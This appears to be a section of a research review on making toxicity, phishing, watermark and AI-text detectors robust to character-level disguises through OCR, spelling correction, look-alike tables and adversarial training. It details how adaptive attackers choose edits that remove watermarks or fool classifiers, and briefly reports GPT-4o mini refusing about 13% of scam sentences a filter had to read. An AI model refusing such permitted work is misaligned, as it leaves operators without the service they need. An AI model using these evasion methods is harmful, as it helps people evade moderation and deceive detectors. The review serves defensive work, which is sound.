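In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) proposed the OCR round trip as a defence for existing models because it doesn't require retraining them. They showed that one edit with no visible effect could make many language systems perform significantly worse, and three could make most of them useless. The edits used invisible characters, homoglyphs, characters that change the display order, and characters that delete their neighbours on screen.

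The test of this defence used a program that translates English into French, with 500 altered sentences for each kind of edit. A separate program first carried out any commands hidden in the text, such as deletions, and then drew the text in Unifont, a font that covers an unusually large part of Unicode. Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR engine, read the image after further training on that font.

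The defence completely stopped the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion. It stopped most homoglyph attacks but not all, because Tesseract misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters. The more homoglyphs a sentence contained, the worse the translation became.

The defence lowered the translation program's BLEU score by 6.2% on unaltered sentences because Tesseract sometimes misread them. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one by a person.

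The attacks that OCR stopped completely can also be stopped without it. Unicode cleaning already removes invisible characters, and similar rules can put letters in their displayed order and carry out deletions. The fairest test of OCR is therefore on homoglyphs, where it has the advantage of covering characters that no table lists. Some homoglyph attacks still worked after OCR, and the study measured translation rather than detection.

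### *BitAbuse*: real scam emails

To test how repairs perform on disguises that criminals actually use, Lee and colleagues started with 262,258 emails that people had reported to a website about Bitcoin scams between May 2017 and January 2022. Many came from blackmailers who claimed to have a compromising video of the recipient. Lee and colleagues removed emails that weren't in English and split the rest into 325,580 sentences, of which 26,591 contained disguised words. People worked out what each disguised word should have been.

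Senders had disguised the 26,591 sentences heavily, altering 58% of the words and 26% of the characters with 317 different substitute characters. The sentences fell into three rough groups. In the first, about 8% of the characters were substitutes, often accented vowels. In the second, about a third were substitutes, typically Greek letters. In the third, about two thirds were substitutes, and they came from many alphabets.

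Lee and colleagues also made a larger, artificial set by replacing about 20% of the characters in the other 298,989 sentences. They compared five repair methods, and the table shows the share of words each one returned correctly.

| Repair | Real disguises | Artificial disguises | Both sets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike table | 55.2% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| OCR, one character at a time | 65.3% | 31.8% | 34.5% |
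| Spell checker | 89.1% | 71.3% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7% | 50.3% | 52.0% |
| Character-level BERT | 99.8% | 95.3% | 95.7% |

OCR did better than the look-alike table on real disguises but far worse than the spell checker. It did especially badly on accented letters. One sender had disguised "i have started tracking your internet activities", which OCR read in part as "i hqva stqrtad tracking your tntarnat". It read the Greek "α" in "tracking" correctly, but misread "ą" as "q" and "î" as "t".

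This was a harsh test of OCR because Tesseract read each character on its own. It could not use neighbouring letters to rule out "tntarnat" or compare a letter's size with the rest of the line. A full round trip would probably do better, but the study doesn't show by how much.

In the real disguises, senders had altered 58% of the words, so about 42% were correct before any repair. OCR raised that to 65%. In the artificial set, 42% of the words were also intact, but both OCR and the table scored lower than that, possibly because they damaged words that needed no repair. The measure may exaggerate this harm because it compares words position by position, so a repair that adds one space can make every later word in the sentence count as wrong.

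That rule penalised GPT-4o mini, which sometimes rewrote sentences. For example, it returned part of the sentence above as "i have started taking about internet activities". On a measure that ignores word order, it scored slightly higher than the spell checker on real disguises, 0.90 against 0.87. It also refused to process about 13% of the sentences in the combined set because of their content, which is a problem for a filter meant to read threats and abuse.

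The look-alike table failed partly because it lacked many of the characters. Even a complete table might not identify the intended letter, because senders had used "α" for six different letters: "a", "o", "u", "d", "g" and "q". A program that relies only on the character's shape has the same problem.

Character-level BERT, a version of BERT that takes in characters instead of word pieces, could use the surrounding text. Lee and colleagues trained it on 60% of the sentences. Its near-perfect score on real disguises is probably largely due to repetition, because scammers send the same wording to many people and the test sentences are therefore likely to resemble the training sentences. After training on only 1% of the real sentences, about 270, it still restored 97.0% of the words. After training on 1% of the artificial set, a larger number of sentences with more varied disguises, it restored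 only 53.2%. An operator who receives many copies of the same scam could expect results similar to those on the real sentences, but a new kind of message might be much harder to restore.

Lee and colleagues measured the restored text but did not run a phishing detector on it. They suggest combining OCR with the character-level model so that the model could correct errors such as "tntarnat" from context.

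### Vision-language models read better, but their errors are harder to notice

A vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, can replace Tesseract in the round trip if the operator asks it to copy out the text. *Render Before Reading* tested ten such models on up to 60 pages each, with instructions to copy every page exactly. The pages came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. A word counted as correct only if every character matched, including punctuation and capital letters.

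Zhang and colleagues also scored "critical words", which contain a digit, an "@" or the "://" of a web address, and so include most prices, account numbers and email addresses.

| Model | All words correct | Critical words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 99.9% | 98.5% |
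| GPT-5.5 | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.4% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 97.2% | 92.5% |

When the models copied the same pages from text instead of images, they made no errors, so the mistakes came from reading the images.

Even the lowest score for all words would probably be good enough for a toxicity filter. It would not ruin a watermark test either. If each word is one token, 97.2% accuracy would lower the watermark score in the earlier example (with h = 1) from 7.1 to about 6.7. However, the pages contained ordinary text without disguised words, so the results don't show how these models would read "hąve stąrted". They also leave out pages that a model declined to copy.

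These figures can't be compared directly with those for Tesseract, because *BitAbuse* gave Tesseract single characters from heavily disguised text, while *Render Before Reading* gave the newer models whole pages of clean text. A fair comparison would run both on the same altered pages. The studies do suggest that the kinds of error differ. A spelling corrector could flag "Tntarnat" because it is obviously wrong, but a bank account number with one zero missing looks like any other account number.

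Many of the errors were in long runs of digits, where the models repeated a group or swapped two digits. One account number had six zeros in a row, followed by "12" six times. GPT-5.4 mini left out a zero, and Grok 4.3 added two. Email addresses were easier, and the models copied 906 of 914 correctly.

Even when average accuracy is high, many documents can contain at least one such error. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 0.6% of all words wrong but 7.3% of the critical ones. If an email contains ten critical words and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.927¹⁰, or 47%. For Kimi-K2.6, which got 99.6% of critical words right, the chance is 96%.

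Zhang and colleagues warn that, on identifiers, code and structured data, reading errors can appear as "confident wrong answers rather than as visible failures". They saw the effect of such errors when they tested models on fixing software bugs. To change a line, a model had to quote it exactly, and even a missing underscore made the edit fail. The next table shows how often edits failed because the quoted text did not match the file.

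| Model | Reading text | Reading images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.9% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.8% | 14.5% |

Models could retry after a failed edit, so the share of faults they fixed fell less. It dropped from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini, and stayed at 65% for Kimi-K2.6.

In that test, the software detected each mismatch and rejected the edit, but a detector usually has nothing to compare the text with. If a phishing filter checks a web address against a list of known fraudulent sites, one wrong character can make it miss the site. The filter should therefore take addresses, account numbers and similar strings from the original text, after Unicode cleaning, and use the OCR version only for the surrounding words. It can also compare the two versions and flag any such string that differs for closer inspection.

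Punctuation can change too. On one page, GPT-5.4 mini replaced a double quotation mark with a single one. This matters to a watermark test for the same reason it matters when a cleaning rule replaces curly quotation marks.

### Time and money

Tesseract runs on an operator's own computers and has no per-page fee, but it requires far more computation than Unicode cleaning. *When Vision Fails* describes running OCR on text before it reaches a model as compute-intensive.

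Vision-language models are usually more expensive, because providers charge for both the image and the model's output text. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel page cost as much as about 700 tokens of text with GPT models, and about 1,350 with Kimi-K2.6 and Anthropic's models. The results they drew as images were often short. A typical one in their customer-service tasks had only about 60 tokens as text, so the image could cost more than ten times as much to read.

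Their total bills rose by only 26% to 55%, because much of what the models read, including the instructions, stayed as text. But a round trip also requires the model to copy out the text in the images, which those tasks did not.

A page of 40 lines with 65 characters each holds 2,600 characters, or about 500 tokens at the earlier average of 5.18 characters per token. If a provider charges five times as much per token written as per token read, the round trip with a GPT model costs as much as reading 700 + 5 × 500 = 3,200 tokens, compared with 500 for reading the original text directly. If the model writes 100 tokens per second, copying the page takes about five seconds. The price ratio and the speed are assumptions, and an operator should replace them with current figures.

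The OCR round trip may come to need less computation. Zhang and colleagues cite work on image formats for language models that stores text in up to ten times fewer tokens and recovers it almost without loss. Another way to save computation is to skip turning the image back into characters. *When Vision Fails* describes models that take the image itself as input. This could work for a new toxicity classifier but not for a watermark test, which has to count tokens.

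## Test the defence against an attacker who knows it is there

Adding random typos to a text tests how well a repair step handles accidental errors, but people who want to get past a detector can find edits that work better than random ones. If they can see the result, for instance because a website accepts or rejects a comment at once, they can keep trying until an edit works. An adaptive attacker also knows which repair step the operator uses and looks for edits that survive it.

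Zhang and colleagues' study of watermarks showed how much repeated attempts help, even without a repair step. One random set of character edits per text removed the green-list watermark from 22% of texts. When the researchers could see the watermark test's score and keep the best of ten random sets, the share rose to 55%. With 500 sets it reached 87%. If each set had a 22% chance of working on every text, ten sets would have removed the watermark from 92% of texts. The actual share was only 55%, probably because some texts carry a much stronger watermark than others.

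A repair step widens the gap between how often random edits succeed and how often chosen ones do. Suppose a spelling corrector fixes nine out of ten random typos. An attacker who knows the corrector can make only typos of the kind it gets wrong, and all of them will survive.

### Spelling correctors and the rules of their tests

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two defences from the earlier section on spelling correction: the 2019 word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues and the shared word codes of Jones and colleagues. Both original studies had barred the attacker from changing the first or last letter of a word, changing a word of fewer than four letters, or changing the same word twice. They had also allowed only lowercase English letters, so the attacker could not add spaces.

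These rules were meant to keep each word readable. But people who disguise text have no reason to follow them, as the spam word "v1@gra" shows.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues combined each defence with a BERT classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed up to ten edits per sentence and chose the edits with the defence in place. The table gives the attack success rate with and without the rules.

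| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Attack success within the rules | Attack success without the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| 2019 recogniser | 88.5% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Shared codes | 83.9% | 1.0% | 100% |

The shared codes gave almost complete protection against the edits that the rules allowed, but none against other edits. Jones and colleagues had calculated the exact worst-case accuracy only for the allowed edits.

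Even within the rules, the recogniser did much worse than in 2019, when attacks with two edits succeeded about 23% of the time. The later attack could make more edits and replace a letter with any other, while Pruthi and colleagues had allowed only letters next to it on the keyboard.

The next table shows what happened when the attacker could break one rule and had to keep the others.

| Rule lifted | Attack success, 2019 recogniser | Attack success, shared codes |
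|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| No changes to short words | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| No second change to a word | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| No changes to last letters | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| No changes to first letters | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Lowercase letters only | 99.2% | 98.1% |

First and last letters matter so much because the recogniser ignores the order of the inner letters and relies on the outer two, which were always correct in its training data. Jones and colleagues likewise built their word groups from typos that left the first and last letters intact.

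Lifting the short-word rule made little difference, but the first and last letters were still protected, so a three-letter word had only one letter left to change. The result therefore does not show that short words are safe.

Without the rules, the attacker needed an average of 1.28 edits to fool the classifier with the recogniser in front of it, and 1.47 edits to fool the classifier alone. On this measure the recogniser made the attack slightly easier.

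Some of these successful attacks may have changed the meaning of the text. A single letter can turn "not" into "now" and reverse the meaning of a review, so a human reader would label it differently too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked for this with a program that scores how similar two sentences are. The altered sentences averaged about 0.9 out of 1, but no human readers judged them. The 100% is therefore an upper limit on the share of attacks that succeeded without changing the meaning. The study also did not test newer correctors, such as a large language model that restores text from context, which may handle a wrong first letter better.

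### Accent marks and the OCR round trip

The OCR round trip removes differences that a reader cannot see, so *When Vision Fails* tested edits that a reader can see but easily ignores. Boucher and colleagues added up to five accent marks to each of a set of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with 500 altered examples for each number of marks. They turned each altered comment into an image, used the OCR program TrOCR to read it back, and ran an IBM toxicity classifier on the result.

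The classifier labelled 87.6% of comments correctly with no added marks and 31.8% with five. Two marks reduced its accuracy to below 50%, the level expected from a coin toss. The damage began in the OCR step. In a separate test of TrOCR on short sentences with five marks, the output differed from the input by an average of 12 character edits, or more than two errors per mark.

Boucher and colleagues also asked 194 people to judge twelve altered sentences, six that the defended classifier had labelled correctly and six that it had mislabelled. At least 93.8% of readers chose the right label for each of the six it mislabelled. Readers did worst on "this band sucks anyways", which 80.4% recognised as toxic and the classifier also labelled correctly. Three of the classifier's six errors were harmless sentences that it labelled toxic, including "Pic of the day Wednesday".

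The researchers chose these twelve sentences by hand and preferred short ones with fairly mild language. Their results show that some altered comments fool the classifier and remain easy to read, but not what share of the 500 do both. The researchers report no result for the same marks without the OCR step, so it is unclear whether OCR made the classifier more or less vulnerable to them.

#### Why direct changes to pixels are a different problem

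In this study, the defender's software drew the image, so the attacker could change its pixels only by choosing characters that looked different. Attacks on scanned documents are less constrained, because the attacker supplies the image and can alter any pixel.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tried such an attack on DeepSeek-OCR, a recent model that reads whole pages. They changed the pixels slightly and counted a page as a success only if the new output was at most about 5% similar to the original. None of the nine pages they completed met this standard, and they could not make the model return text of their choice.

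These results do not apply directly to the round trip, where the attacker cannot submit an image. They also offer little reassurance about OCR, because an attack counted as successful only if it changed almost the whole output, whereas one wrong character in a web address may be enough to make a phishing filter fail.

#### Deleting the marks first

Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting combining marks before drawing the text. A combining mark is a separate character that adds an accent or similar sign to the letter before it. All the marks in their experiments fall within the range they propose to delete, so deletion would exactly restore any original text that had no marks in that range.

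They say this fully prevents the attack, but the range contains 112 of the 256 combining marks they count in Unicode. An attacker could try the others, if the defender's font draws them. An attacker could also use an accented letter that has a single code, such as "ñ", which contains no separate mark to delete. A cleaning program has to split such letters into a plain letter and a mark before it can delete the mark.

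Deleting accents also damages text in languages that need them, as with the French words for "fisherman" and "sinner". For such languages, Boucher and colleagues suggest training the OCR program on altered text. They warn that it might then learn to read characters that people can no longer recognise, creating a new mismatch between what the detector reads and what people see.

### Repairs in front of a watermark test

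Zhang and colleagues tested repairs with five watermarks. Two use green lists. In the original scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the list depends on the previous token, while Unigram uses one fixed list. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, scores candidate tokens with a secret key and picks the one with the highest score. DIP and Unbias reorder the vocabulary with a key and then adjust the tokens' probabilities.

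The attacker could edit at most 10% of a text's tokens and could combine two kinds of edit in one word, such as a letter swap and a homoglyph. An appendix reports the same results for some undefended tests but gives the limit as 13%, so the real limit may have been slightly higher. LanguageTool, a common spelling and grammar checker, corrected the spelling, and Tesseract did the OCR.

For each repair, the attacker chose edits likely to survive it. The table shows the share of these edited watermarked texts that the test missed before and after the repair.

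| Watermark | Edits chosen to survive spelling correction: no repair | After spelling correction | Edits chosen to survive OCR: no repair | After OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original green list | 54.3% | 42.5% | 52.1% | 50.4% |
| Unigram | 95.0% | 87.0% | 59.0% | 47.8% |
| SynthID | 36.4% | 40.5% | 41.2% | 54.1% |
| DIP | 91.3% | 89.2% | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| Unbias | 91.3% | 89.2% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
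| Average | 73.7% | 69.7% | 63.8% | 68.1% |

Spelling correction helped slightly on average, although it made detection worse for SynthID. OCR increased the average number of misses. It improved detection for the original green-list watermark and Unigram but worsened it for the other three. The gain for the original green list was less than two percentage points, and the paper gives no margins of error, so that gain may be due to chance.

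Two simpler repairs did better than OCR. Deleting suspicious characters reduced the average attack success rate from 72.9% to 63.2%, and Unicode normalisation reduced it from 74.1% to 67.4%.

#### Why Unigram differed

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Unigram resisted the attack on OCR because its key does not depend on earlier tokens, which makes effective edits harder to find. This fits the earlier account of the watermark test, in which a wrong token under Unigram affects only its own position. But the explanation is incomplete at best, because the attack succeeded on 87% of Unigram texts when the repair was a spelling corrector, and the key does not depend on earlier tokens in that case either. Something about the edits chosen to survive OCR must also have made them work poorly against Unigram, since they removed its watermark less often even without a repair.

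#### Results that are missing

An operator would also want to know how well the repairs work against an attacker who does not expect them. The paper reports results for this kind of attack only without a repair, when it succeeded on about 66% of texts. Spelling correction would be well worth having against careless users if it reduced that figure to 20%, even if it failed against skilled ones, but it would be of little use against anyone if the figure stayed at 60%.

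The paper also gives no results for the defended tests on unaltered watermarked text. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in misses after OCR to reading errors caused by the attacker's edits. That is plausible, but OCR makes some errors on any text, and a few errors can push a short text below the detection threshold. For example, if half the vocabulary is on the green list, a 100-token text with 75 green tokens has a z-score of (75 − 50)/5 = 5.0. In the earlier rough calculation with h = 1, a character error rate of 5% would reduce this to about 2.9 on average, below the threshold of 4, even without an attack. Running the defended tests on unaltered watermarked text would show how much of the rise comes from OCR itself.

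The study also tested a narrow range of repairs. It normalised text with a standard Python library that does not include a confusables table, so it did not test the repair that works best against homoglyphs.

Each repair also ran alone, which favours an attacker who combines edits. Suppose someone writes "harbour" as "harbuor" with a Cyrillic "а". Alone, the table can restore the Latin "a" but leaves the swapped letters, and the spelling corrector has two errors to undo. If the table runs first, the corrector only has to undo the swap. An operator who uses both should therefore test them in sequence, against edits chosen to survive both.

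### Can an attacker get past any fixed defence?

Zhang and colleagues claim that every fixed defence can be beaten by at least one set of edits. Their evidence is the experiment with four repairs, which illustrates the claim but cannot prove it for every possible defence.

Without a limit on the edits, the claim is trivially true, because the attacker could replace the whole text. With a limit, its truth depends partly on whether the edits destroy information, as in the earlier example of "bok", which could stand for "book" or "box".

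Some edits never create such an ambiguity. If an attacker can only add zero-width characters to English text that had none, deleting those characters always restores the original, so the attacker cannot get past this fixed defence. Real attackers can make other edits, but the example shows that the claim depends on which edits are allowed.

#### What a limit on edits changes

A repair that chooses wrong words helps the attacker only if it chooses enough of them to change the detector's decision. Suppose a Unigram text has 200 tokens, 150 of them green, and the green list covers half the vocabulary. To exceed a z-score of 4, the text needs at least 129 green tokens. Suppose also that the repair returns one token, possibly the wrong one, for each token the attacker edited, and leaves the rest alone. An attacker who can edit 10% of the tokens can then turn at most 20 green tokens red. That leaves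 at least 130, so the test still detects the watermark.

The margin disappears for shorter texts. A 100-token text with 75 green tokens needs 71 to exceed the threshold, so it can lose only four, but the 10% limit allows ten edits. The margin also disappears when each token's list depends on the token before it. Each wrong token can then turn two green positions non-green, so 20 edits could reduce the 200-token text from 150 green tokens to 110.

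These examples use invented texts and an idealised repair, but measurements also show that edits remove a watermark less often from longer texts. Zhang and colleagues made random character edits to 10% of the tokens in French texts with the original green-list watermark. The edits removed the watermark from 12.1% of texts with 100 tokens, but only 0.8% of texts with 200. The extra length helped less with SynthID, where the share fell from 15.4% to 9.7%.

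#### What readability and access change

An attacker usually needs the text to remain presentable as well. A spammer may accept text full of odd spellings, but a student handing in an essay probably cannot. Zhang and colleagues asked 15 people to rate texts from 0 to 3 for grammar, correctness and fluency. Unaltered watermarked texts averaged 2.63, texts with random character edits 2.24, and texts with synonyms swapped in 1.26. The raters did not judge the combined edits from the repair tests. Those edits may look worse because they can put two changes in one word.

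The attacker also needs a way to learn which edits work. Zhang and colleagues attacked the original green-list watermark on text from the model OPT-1.3B. They succeeded on 50% of texts with limited access to the watermark test and 91% with unlimited access, compared with 22% for random edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that edits chosen to fool one classifier fooled another considerably less often. An operator can therefore make an attack harder without improving the repair, by hiding exact scores and limiting repeated submissions of similar texts.

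The operator could also vary the defence, for example by choosing the font at random each time. The attacker would then need edits that work in every font the operator uses. None of these studies tested such a defence, and it would not help if the same edits worked in all the fonts.

### Train the classifier on altered text instead

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that typo correctors give a false sense of security and that adversarial training is more promising. Adversarial training means training a classifier on altered texts with the correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the alterations.

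This seems to conflict with the 2019 results of Pruthi and colleagues, in which further training on misspelled reviews barely helped.

The 2024 experiment trained a BERT classifier on film-review sentences and kept producing new altered sentences as the classifier changed. Training also rewarded the classifier for giving the same answer to a sentence before and after it was altered. One version of the training used sentences with a single character edit, and another used sentences with replaced words. Each result for adversarial training is an average of five runs.

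| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Attack success, one character edit | Attack success, replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| With character edits | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| With replaced words | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training with character edits cut the success of such attacks by about two thirds. The newer training method probably explains much of the difference from 2019, but neither study compared the two methods under the same attack.

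The 2024 figures allow a rough comparison with the 2019 recogniser. Without the rules on edits, the attack fooled the classifier behind the recogniser every time, using 1.28 edits on average. Every success needs at least one edit, so at most 28% needed two or more. A single edit was therefore enough for at least 72% of the sentences, compared with 20.3% for the classifier trained on character edits.

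This is good evidence for adversarial training, but the test was favourable. The classifier was tested against the same attack that had supplied its training examples, and that attack made only one edit per sentence. Pruthi and colleagues found the training harmful at two edits, and the newer study does not report results for more than one.

The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered sentences by 5.2 percentage points and gave no protection against replaced words. Training on replaced words reduced accuracy on unaltered sentences by 11.5 points and made character edits slightly more successful. An operator therefore has to decide which attacks matter most before choosing the training examples.

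Adversarial training is possible only for a detector that learns from examples. A green-list watermark test counts tokens by a fixed rule and has nothing to train, so its designers would have to change the watermark. Developers of toxicity and phishing classifiers can combine training on altered text with a repair step, but they should then train on altered text that has passed through that step, because a corrector's wrong guesses are ordinary words that look nothing like the misspellings they replace.

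## Measure the harm to unaltered text and decide whether to use the step

A repair step processes every text that reaches the detector, though most need no repair. Even the best word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues lowered a classifier's accuracy on unaltered film reviews by two percentage points. The harm is greater when a detector accuses people, because one error can make a student lose a grade or a customer lose an account. The operator should measure the effect on innocent writers before turning the repair on.

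### Test four groups of texts, with and without the repair

The test needs texts that the detector should flag and texts that it should not, with an altered and an unaltered copy of each. The detector scores all four groups twice, once with the repair and once without.

| Texts | Result of a good repair | What a bad result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, altered | The detector catches more | The repair misses the edits or guesses the wrong words |
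| Guilty, unaltered | The detector catches as many as before | The repair removes evidence |
| Innocent, altered | False alarms fall or stay low | The repair makes harmless errors look suspicious |
| Innocent, unaltered | False alarms stay the same | The repair damages ordinary writing |

Researchers often leave out innocent texts with alterations, although typos and stray invisible characters are common in ordinary writing.

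The detection threshold must stay the same for every group of texts, because choosing a new one for each group can hide a rise in false alarms. Shill and Nandi took 1,440 human texts from RAID and used half of them to find the score that only 1% exceeded. At that threshold, Binoculars flagged 6 of the other 720 texts. After Shill and Nandi added zero-width characters, it flagged 886 of the 1,440.

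The threshold should also be one the operator could use in practice. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, the detector caught 98.5% of machine-written texts at its default threshold, but had a 76% false positive rate on academic writing. At a threshold strict enough to remove those false alarms, it caught only 1.2%. An improvement measured at the default would be of little use to a school that can't accept so many false accusations.

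If the repair raises both detection and false alarms, the operator should check whether it does better than lowering the detector's threshold, which also raises both. To do this, the operator can adjust the thresholds until the detector raises the same number of false alarms with and without the repair, then compare how many texts it correctly flags. Cui and colleagues made this check on the trained component they added to Binoculars. Its advantage over Binoculars with cleaning alone shrank from 5.0 percentage points to 4.0.

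A small sample can miss serious harm. If a detector flags none of 300 innocent texts, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 innocent texts with no false positives.

The operator should also report results separately for each kind and length of text, because an average can hide harm to some of them. Fast-DetectGPT flagged only 21 of 7,521 human texts in the study by Cui and colleagues, who still could not rule out a rate above 1% for poetry or for Reddit posts. When Shill and Nandi cut human texts to 50 words, RADAR flagged 61% of them at a threshold meant to flag 1%.

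The machine-written texts in the test should come from the language models that people are likely to use. Binoculars ranked ChatGPT's texts above human ones every time, with an AUROC of 1.000, but scored 0.430 on texts from one setting of MPT, an older model. That difference was three times the drop in AUROC caused by the worst attack on Binoculars in the study.

### What cleaning did for innocent writers

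Shill and Nandi ran nine detectors on RAID texts with eleven kinds of alteration, which gave 99 combinations. When they altered only the machine-written texts, AUROC appeared to rise in 22 combinations. When they altered the human texts in the same way, AUROC rose significantly in none and fell significantly in 39. They found the same pattern in DetectRL, a second collection with different topics and language models.

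The next table shows the share of altered human texts that each detector flagged before cleaning. The last two columns show how far cleaning restored detection of machine-written texts containing homoglyphs, with 100% meaning a full return to the rate for unaltered texts. The short look-alike table has 47 entries, and the full list is the Unicode Consortium's.

| Detector | Human texts flagged, zero-width characters | Human texts flagged, homoglyphs | Detection restored, short table | Detection restored, full list |
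|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 98% | 0% | 93% | 86% |
| Average log rank | 81% | 0% | 86% | 82% |
| Binoculars | 62% | 0% | 97% | 98% |
| Lastde | 10% | 71% | 87% | 80% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-Neo | 2% | 1% | 95% | 95% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-2 XL | 0% | 13% | 92% | 92% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-2 | 0% | 70% | 90% | 93% |
| RADAR | 0% | 0% | 104% | 105% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0% | 0% | 94% | 81% |

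A detector that is more accurate on unaltered text can wrongly flag more human writing once the text is altered. Fast-DetectGPT ranked unaltered texts more accurately with the Falcon-7B models its designers recommend than with GPT-Neo. But with Falcon-7B it flagged 99.9% of human texts containing zero-width characters, against 2% for GPT-Neo.

Cleaning removed this danger by deleting the zero-width characters, applying the short table and then normalising the text with NFKC. The log-probability test's false positive rate on the affected human texts fell from 98.5% to 1.0%, and all nine detectors caught as many machine-written texts as they had before the alteration. Cleaning restored 97% of the texts exactly. The rest differed only because NFKC had also changed some of the original characters.

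Cui and colleagues found a similar benefit when they applied RAID's eleven alterations to 1,000 human-written texts. Their detector, which cleans each text first, flagged only one text across the ten alterations that kept the writer's wording. Cleaning did not help with the eleventh, paraphrasing by a language model. On the paraphrased texts, every detector they show exceeded the study's 1% limit on false alarms.

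### Why the longer list did more harm

Shill and Nandi conclude that the full list is worse than the short table, although on DetectRL it turned 98.0% of the substituted characters back into the right letters, compared with 61.8% for the short table. They report that the full list did not recover detection and that it raised false alarms on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors, while the short table raised them for none.

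The claim about detection is too strong. On RAID, the full list restored between 80% and 105% of normal detection, and the short table between 86% and 104%. The full list did worse for four detectors, slightly better for three and equally well for two. It had little chance to do better, because the short table reversed 99.3% of the substitutions. The large difference in coverage comes from DetectRL, where the attack also swapped words and Shill and Nandi report no detection results for the full list.

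The evidence of harm to unaltered text is stronger. On RAID, the full list rewrote 330 of 2,160 unaltered texts, or 15.3%, and the short table rewrote 60. The full list is meant for catching deceptive names, so some of its replacements are wrong for ordinary text. For example, it can turn "It" written with a look-alike capital "I" into "lt", with a lowercase "l". Each unnecessary change alters the tokens of a harmless text and may push its score over the threshold.

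A rule for repeated spaces may have caused some of the extra false alarms. The full-list version probably included such a rule, because it repaired texts with repeated spaces and the short table didn't. When Shill and Nandi added a rule for spaces to the short table, false alarms rose for one detector. The fairer comparison is therefore probably four detectors with the full list against one with the short table and the added rule. Shill and Nandi don't report how large any of these increases were.

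### Names, dialect and code

Spelling correctors change unaltered text more than a short table does, and they do the most harm to names. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) describes a corrector that changed "Beatty" to "Beauty" and "Riddle" to "Middle". Names tend to recur in a text, and the program made the same mistake each time, so it could change "Tom Riddle" to "Tom Middle" throughout an essay about the Harry Potter villain.

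The paper suggests treating a word as more probable once it has appeared in the text, which should protect repeated names. It also notes that correctors that change too much look better on text with many errors. An operator who tests only on altered text may therefore choose the corrector that does the most harm to unaltered text.

Making better use of context does not remove the problem. *A context sensitive real-time Spell Checker with language adaptability* (2019) reports a test on published text in 24 languages, where any word the program marked as an error was a false alarm. False alarms were few, and the most frequent in English were names and foreign words, such as "Oblonsky" from *Anna Karenina*. In *Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets* (2014), a program that standardised the spelling of tweets sometimes wrongly changed less common versions of family names.

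None of these three studies ran a detector on the corrected text. They show that correctors damage names, but not how often that damage causes a detector to wrongly flag a text.

The evidence on code is limited. Cui and colleagues warn that a look-alike table can rewrite characters in code and web addresses, but exempting code, web addresses and numbers from cleaning changed none of their results. Their texts came from sources such as news, recipes and Reddit, which probably contain little code, so a programming forum would need to run its own test.

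In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly, so a grammar corrector that changes it to "she is working" changes the meaning. There seem to be no published tests of how often correctors make such changes to dialect before a detector runs, or whether those changes make a false accusation more likely.

### Does correcting someone's English make it look machine-written?

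More research exists on second-language writers, but it mostly concerns edits made before a text is submitted. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from the TOEFL, an English exam. As restated in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, but only 11.6% after ChatGPT had improved the word choice. This is probably because a limited vocabulary makes a text predictable, which these detectors treated as a sign of machine writing.

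Recent commercial detectors respond to such help in the opposite way. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used 306 abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2015, before tools like ChatGPT existed. Two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged none of the originals. After the language model Gemini 3 Flash improved the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The model was told to make at least some changes and was not limited to grammar, so a light correction might have a smaller effect.

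Human editing can raise one detector's false positive rate and lower another's. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared manuscripts by second-language writers before and after professional editing. Among the 104,752 pairs from before ChatGPT, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. A second table in the paper gives the changes as +5.4 and −13.0 percentage points, so their direction is more certain than their size. The rates are also a poor guide to how each detector would perform if properly set up, because the study used one threshold of 0.5 for all 13.

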